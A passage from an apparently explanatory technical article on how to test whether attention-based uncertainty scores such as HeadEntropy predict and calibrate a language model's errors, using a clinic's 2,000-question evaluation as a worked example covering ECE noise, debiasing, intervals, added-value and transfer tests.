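|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT-LITE, average of three text tasks | 10.7% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 3.8% |
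| DIRECTOR, ordinary vision transformer on CIFAR-10 | 12.5% | 9.2% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| Calibration Attention, vision transformer on CIFAR-100 | 6.9% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 1.5% |

In all three rows, scaling the original model gives a lower ECE than modifying it. DIRECTOR and Calibration Attention still help when combined with temperature scaling, so they correct some miscalibration that a single temperature does not. Both involve further training and can change the model's accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from their treatment of uncertainty.

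All three designs have also been tested only on tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. Dao and colleagues came closest to testing a chatbot when they adapted Qwen-2.5, a language model with about half a billion parameters, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. When they applied DIRECTOR to its last three blocks, ECE fell from 5.9% to 5.5%.

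## How to run a test on a given model

Suppose a clinic plans to use an open language model and wants to use HeadEntropy to decide which answers its staff should check. The clinic has 2,000 questions with reference answers, and the model gets about 20% of them wrong. The steps below also apply to any other attention score. The clinic should make the choices in the early steps before it sees any results, because choosing a layer, a label or a test set afterwards can make a useless score look informative.

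### Fixing the score in advance

The clinic writes down the score's formula, the tokens it averages over, the heads and layers it uses, and whether a high value should mean an error. In a test with 200 wrong and 800 right answers, a score unrelated to errors has an AUROC between about 0.455 and 0.545 in 95% of samples. If the clinic computed 32 such scores, one for each layer, and reported only the best, the reported AUROC would average about 0.55. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, which limits this inflation, but trying several formulas and pooling rules adds to it.

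Fixing the score's direction before the test makes it possible for the score to fail. Ostmeier and colleagues predicted that wider attention means more errors, so an AUROC of 0.40 would be evidence against their rule, even though the reversed score would have an AUROC of 0.60. The clinic could adopt the reversed rule but would need to test it on new questions.

The clinic should also fix the sampling temperature, the maximum reply length, and how it counts refusals and replies that hit the length limit. These settings can change both the labels and the score.

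### Choosing the unit

The clinic sends out whole answers, so it needs one score and one label per answer. A newspaper checking long summaries might prefer a score and label for each claim, and a researcher studying where mistakes begin might prefer them for each token.

Smaller units give more labels from the same number of questions, but the labels aren't independent. Suppose 100 summaries contain ten claims each, and correctness has a correlation of 0.3 between claims from the same summary. The 1,000 claims then contain about as much information on the error rate as 270 independent ones. The newspaper should therefore keep all claims from a summary in the same part of the data, and resample whole summaries when it calculates intervals.

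Word type can also distort a token-level test. Words like "the" are almost never factual errors, while names and numbers often are. If a head attends differently to names than to "the", its score can separate wrong tokens from right ones even if it carries no information about whether a particular name is correct. The researcher should therefore compare correct names with incorrect names. If the AUROC falls to 0.5 in that comparison, the score was detecting the type of word.

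### Validating the labels

Even a good judging model can fail on a new kind of question. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judging model against people before using it on a new task, and they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If a doctor and the judging model each mark 80% of answers as correct, they would agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.69. A judge that marked every answer as correct would agree with the doctor 80% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

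If the label comes from a graded measure, the clinic also has to fix the cut-off in advance, because the choice of cut-off can change which score performs best. Huang and colleagues varied the ROUGE-L cut-off for GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions. The negative log of the sequence probability had the lowest AUROC of the scores they compared when the cut-off was below 0.2, and the highest when it was above 0.8.

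A judge with high agreement can still bias the test if its mistakes are related to the score. To check this, the clinic could have doctors rate 150 answers with high HeadEntropy and 150 with low HeadEntropy, without showing them the scores, and compare how often the judge is wrong in each group. If the judge is wrong about 10% of the time, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the check would probably detect a ten-point difference but miss a three-point one. If HeadEntropy predicts the judge's labels but not the doctors', that is evidence against the score, however large the automatically labelled test is.

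### Splitting the questions

The clinic randomly assigns 1,000 questions to fitting the calibration map and 1,000 to testing it. Questions about the same patient or from the same document should go in the same half, or the test questions will partly repeat the fitting questions.

Any further choice that depends on labels needs its own data. In an image classification experiment, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) used 20,000 images to fit the map, 5,000 to set the bin edges and 25,000 to measure the calibration error. If the clinic wants to select heads or train a classifier, it should use answers from outside both halves.

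A logistic map suits 1,000 answers because it has only two parameters. A fitted slope close to zero means HeadEntropy hardly predicts errors here, and a clearly negative slope contradicts the rule the clinic wrote down. The clinic should also plot error rates by score in the fitting half, in case errors are common at both extremes of attention.

### Sampling noise in ECE

The clinic sorts its 1,000 test answers by predicted probability and puts them into ten bins of 100. With a true error rate $p$ of 20%, the observed rate in a bin of $n = 100$ has a standard error of

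$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} = 0.04$$

A normally distributed quantity is, on average, about 0.8 standard errors from its mean. Even a perfectly calibrated score therefore has an average gap, which is its ECE, of about 0.032. The ECE would exceed 0.045 in about one test in twenty.

| Test questions | Answers per bin | Standard error in a bin | ECE with perfect calibration |
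|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.089 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The table assumes an error rate of 20% in every bin. With a useful score, the error rate differs between bins, which makes the noise somewhat smaller.

The clinic fits the map on only 1,000 answers, which adds further noise. A logistic map raises the expected ECE from 0.032 to about 0.035. Histogram binning, which estimates a separate rate for each of the ten bins, raises it to about 0.045.

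*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated this problem with confidence values modelled on those of real image classifiers. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a separate simulation, detecting a miscalibration of two percentage points took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500, only a miscalibration above ten points was reliably detectable. The clinic can therefore use its test to detect a badly wrong map, but not to confirm that a map is nearly perfect.

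The clinic can use simulation to find the noise level for its own probabilities. It keeps the 1,000 predicted probabilities and randomly generates new labels from them. For example, it marks an answer with a 13% chance of error as wrong 13% of the time. It then calculates ECE and repeats the process 1,000 times. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, the probabilities are probably miscalibrated.

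### Correcting the bias

Noise inflates ECE, but wide bins can hide real calibration errors because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Kumar and colleagues found that 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02 for a recalibrated image classifier, when the real error was at least twice that. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but increases noise.

A debiased estimate subtracts the expected noise from each bin. For squared calibration error, Kumar and colleagues analyse a formula from weather forecasting:

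$$\sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(r_m - e_m)^2 - \frac{e_m(1-e_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

Here $r_m$ is the predicted error rate in bin $m$, $e_m$ the observed rate, $n_m$ the number of answers in the bin and $n$ the total number of answers. Take a bin of 100 answers with a predicted rate of 20%. If 24% are wrong, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0018, so the gap is no larger than noise would produce. If 30% are wrong, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0021, so the gap is clear evidence of miscalibration. The sum over bins can be slightly negative. With $B$ bins, the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$ with the correction and to $B$ without it.

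Ordinary ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no equally simple formula. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes how to treat each observed rate as the centre of a normal distribution, calculate how much this variation would add to ECE, and subtract that amount.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers, which had less bias than bins of equal width. They also propose a method that adds bins as long as the observed rates rise steadily from one bin to the next. That method is risky for attention scores because the rates don't rise steadily if errors are common at both extremes of attention. The method then stops at one or two wide bins and can hide the problem the clinic is looking for.

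Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins. They split the test answers into five parts and use four of them to fit a correction to the predicted probabilities. On the remaining part, they measure how much the correction helps, and they repeat this for each part. For the absolute error, the estimate is the average of

$$\text{sign}\bigl(\hat g(r) - r\bigr)\,(E - r)$$

where $r$ is the predicted probability of error, $\hat g(r)$ the corrected one, and $E$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose $r$ is 0.20, the true rate is 0.30 and the correction moves the probability up to 0.22. Wrong answers then contribute 0.80 and right answers −0.20, which average to 0.10, exactly the size of the gap. Only the direction of the correction matters. If it moved the wrong way, the average would be −0.10, so a poor correction lowers the estimate.

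They tested the method on classifiers for tabular data, with simulated labels so that the true calibration error was known. For the absolute error with two classes, most estimators fitted and evaluated on the same answers gave values that were too high in 69% to 98% of trials. The versions of V-ECE were too high in 13% to 34% of trials, and the default version typically gave 84% of the true error. However, ordinary ECE with 15 equally filled bins was about as accurate overall. The clinic could reasonably report both, since ECE tends to be too high and V-ECE too low.

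### Intervals and paired comparisons

The clinic should report ranking and calibration separately, each with an interval. A bootstrap interval works well for AUROC. The clinic draws 1,000 questions from its test half with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates AUROC. It repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. With 200 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.70, that range would be about 0.66 to 0.74.

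The same procedure fails for ECE when calibration is good. Resampling adds a second round of noise, so a perfectly calibrated score with a measured ECE of 0.032 would average about 0.045 in the resamples, and the interval would never include zero. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* that bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely when the calibration error was small.

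Their alternative calculates each answer's residual, the outcome minus the predicted probability, and multiplies the residuals of every pair of answers in the same bin. If the predictions are calibrated, the products average zero. If every probability in the bin is 0.1 too low, they average 0.01, the square of the error. Sun and colleagues derive an interval for this estimate that allows for its different behaviour near zero. For one image classifier after temperature scaling, the calibration error was 5.2%, with a 90% interval from 4.3% to 6.0%, on a test set of 10,000 images. If the interval includes zero, the test can't distinguish the model from a calibrated one. This doesn't prove that the model is calibrated, and a small test will often give such an interval.

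To compare HeadEntropy with another score, the clinic should calculate the difference in AUROC within each resample. Both scores are tested on the same easy and hard questions, so much of the noise cancels. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.022 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.014. Treating the two results as independent would give 0.031. An advantage of 0.04 would be convincing only with the smaller standard error.

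Ostmeier and colleagues compared scores within each pair of model and dataset. HeadEntropy beat each competing untrained score in 17 to 20 of the 24 pairs, which is stronger evidence than a higher average alone. But the pairs reuse the same five models and five datasets, so they aren't 24 independent trials.

The clinic also wants to send out answers unchecked only if they have less than a 2% chance of being wrong. Even if the 100 least uncertain test answers are all correct, the true error rate in that group could be almost 3%. To support the 2% limit with 95% confidence, the clinic needs about 150 answers with no errors. One or two errors would rule out the plan at this sample size, although AUROC would barely change.

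### Testing added value

The clinic gets output entropy and reply length without looking at attention, so HeadEntropy is worth using only if it improves on them. The clinic fits two logistic regressions on the fitting half. The basic one predicts errors from output entropy and length, and the extended one also includes HeadEntropy. It then compares their log loss on the test half:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[E_i \log r_i + (1-E_i)\log(1-r_i)\bigr]$$

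Lower log loss is better, and predicting a 20% chance of error for every answer gives 0.50 if 20% of the answers are wrong. Log loss suits this comparison because better ranking and better probabilities both lower it. If the extended model raises a wrong answer's probability of error from 0.2 to 0.3, the loss on that answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20. The same change on a right answer raises the loss from 0.22 to 0.36.

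The comparison has to use new questions because adding a predictor never worsens the fit on the old ones. On new questions, a useless predictor raises log loss by about $1/(2n)$ on average, where $n$ is the number of fitting questions, or 0.0005 for the clinic. By the same approximation, 1,024 separate head values would add about 0.5 to the loss, as much as the constant prediction's total loss. The approximation isn't accurate for so many predictors, but it shows why a classifier with one weight per head needs far more data or strong limits on its weights.

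Suppose the basic model has a log loss of 0.450 and the extended one 0.440. If the per-question differences in log loss have a standard deviation of 0.15, the improvement of 0.010 has a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.019, so HeadEntropy probably adds a little information. If the interval includes zero, the clinic has no evidence that attention helps, even if HeadEntropy has a fairly good AUROC by itself.

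The clinic should make the basic model as good as it can, because otherwise HeadEntropy might only be compensating for a badly chosen baseline. The model may need to use the logarithm of length or fit a curve to it, and it could include perplexity and the lowest token probability as well as output entropy. For RAUQ, the basic model must include perplexity, because RAUQ already contains the token probabilities.

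### Testing transfer

The clinic then applies the unchanged map to another medical specialty, to longer prompts and to a newer version of the model. Each setting needs its own labelled questions, again split into a fitting half and a test half. The clinic refits the map on the fitting half and compares the refitted and unchanged maps on the test half.

Suppose the model gets 35% of questions wrong in the new specialty, but the distribution of HeadEntropy is the same as before for both right and wrong answers. AUROC is then unchanged, but the overall odds of an error rise from 0.25 to 0.54, so the odds at every score rise by the same factor of 2.15. A predicted error probability of 10% should now be 19%, and one of 50% should be 68%.

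Changing only the constant $b$ in the logistic map corrects all of these probabilities. The clinic should therefore try the unchanged map first, then a new constant, and then a new slope as well. If a new constant is enough, a few hundred labelled answers may be sufficient, since a 35% error rate estimated from 200 answers has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues also note that recalibrating on labelled data from the new setting takes few samples because there are few parameters to fit. A new slope means the strength of the relation has changed, and a slope of the opposite sign would contradict the original rule.

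The difference in log loss between the unchanged and fully refitted maps measures how much the transfer worsens the predictions. V-ECE uses the same principle, estimating how wrong probabilities are by how much a correction improves them. If refitting removes most of the excess loss, HeadEntropy is still informative, but the map must be refitted with local labels. If the refitted map does no better than predicting the new error rate for every case, the relation between HeadEntropy and error has disappeared.

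To test the effect of context length, the clinic can add irrelevant text to the same questions. Before comparing scores from a new model version, it should check that the number of heads and the attention software haven't changed. If the new version was trained separately, there is no obvious reason to expect a map that works for head 28 in layer 13 of the old version to work for the head with the same number in the new one.

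### Changing attention directly

All these tests are observational, since they record attention and errors as they occur. To find out whether wide attention contributes to errors, researchers have to change how widely the model spreads its attention while keeping the question the same.

In *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came close to such a test while studying a way to process long prompts faster. Parallel context encoding splits the prompt into pieces and processes each separately, so that only the final question can attend to all of them. Models trained in the usual way have never seen such input. In Llama-3.1-8B, the raw attention scores became smaller, which flattens the softmax, so attention entropy rose and performance fell. In language modelling, the correlation between entropy and performance was about 0.95 in absolute value.

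Zhang and colleagues then reduced the entropy in two ways. They put the same short text before every piece, so that the pieces shared one attention sink. Separately, they made the model use only the few pieces that received the most attention. Both methods lowered entropy and recovered part of the lost performance. The table shows results for the second method with prompts of 8,000 tokens.

| Task | Ordinary processing | 64 pieces | 64 pieces, best number selected | 64 pieces, one selected |
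|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying from examples in the prompt | 66.0% | 10.8% | 36.0% | 26.0% |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 60.3% | 33.0% | 48.8% | 45.8% |
| Finding planted information | 99.5% | 0% | 24.9% | 21.6% |

The questions were the same throughout, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gains. That makes the gains better evidence than a correlation would be that attention patterns affect errors. But narrower attention helped only up to a point. Selecting one piece, which should narrow attention the most, gave worse results than selecting two for the planted information and five for the other tasks.

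The experiment also changed more than the spread of attention. Selecting pieces removes irrelevant text as well as narrowing attention, and a shared opening text changes the vectors inside the model. Either the removal of irrelevant text or the change in vectors could improve performance by itself.

The study also doesn't show that attention entropy is calibrated. It compares averages between ways of processing a prompt and doesn't predict which answers will be wrong. It doesn't fit a map from entropy to error probability or compare predicted error rates with observed ones. Whether entropy causes errors is a separate question from whether it is calibrated. For example, a thermometer reading can accurately predict illness, even though warming the thermometer doesn't make anyone ill.

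A cleaner intervention would multiply all of a head's raw attention scores by a constant. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, multiplying by 1.5 lowers the entropy of the attention weights from 0.83 to 0.62 without changing how the tokens rank. The clinic could run each test question with factors of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 and count the answers that change. If the 0.8 factor, which spreads attention more evenly, turns 60 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, the error rate rises by three percentage points, with a standard error of about one.

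Testing both wider and narrower attention matters because any disturbance can damage a trained model. If errors increase in both cases, damage is the likelier explanation. The clinic can also apply its original map to the altered runs. If HeadEntropy rises and the error rate doesn't, the map will overstate the risk, which shows that spread can change for reasons unrelated to errors.

### Getting access to the weights

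All of this requires access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues' methods alter the attention layers, so they left out closed models. A company's text interface may provide some token probabilities. Those are enough for the basic model in the added-value test, but not for calculating HeadEntropy. The clinic could test the attention of a second, open model instead, but a good result would apply only to that pair of models.

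Even with an open model, the attention weights may not be available by default, because fast attention software processes them in small blocks and discards each block after use. For a model with 1,024 heads and a prompt of 8,000 tokens, storing all of them takes about 131 gigabytes (65 billion numbers at two bytes each). Storing only the rows for a 20-token answer takes about 0.33 gigabytes.

Ostmeier and colleagues point out that HeadEntropy requires only one running average per head, so the software can discard each row of the attention maps after summarising it. Someone still has to modify the fast code or switch to a slower version that exposes the attention weights. Different versions round numbers differently and can occasionally produce different replies, so the clinic should save each reply and calculate the score on that exact text.

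### What each outcome would mean

| Outcome on new questions | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The AUROC interval includes 0.5 | The test found no evidence that the score ranks errors in this model, though a small effect is possible |
| AUROC is clearly below 0.5 | The predicted direction is wrong here, and the reversed rule needs a new test |
| AUROC is near 0.5 and calibration error is within noise | The map mostly reproduces the overall error rate and can't help choose which answers to check |
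| AUROC is clearly above 0.5 but calibration error exceeds noise | The score can help choose answers to check, but its probabilities aren't reliable with this map |
| AUROC is clearly above 0.5 and calibration error is within noise | The score and map give useful probabilities for questions like these, within the precision of the test |
| Log loss doesn't improve when the attention score joins output entropy and length | There is no evidence that attention adds anything to signals already available |
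| The unchanged map fails in a new setting, but a refitted one works | The score still predicts errors, but each new setting needs labelled answers |
| The refitted map fails too | The relation between the score and errors doesn't hold in the new setting |
| The unchanged map works in every setting tested | The calibration extends to those settings, and others remain untested |
| Errors follow a controlled change in attention spread | Attention spread probably affects errors in this model, and calibration remains a separate question |
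| Errors don't follow the change | Spread may still predict errors in normal use, as a symptom and not a cause |
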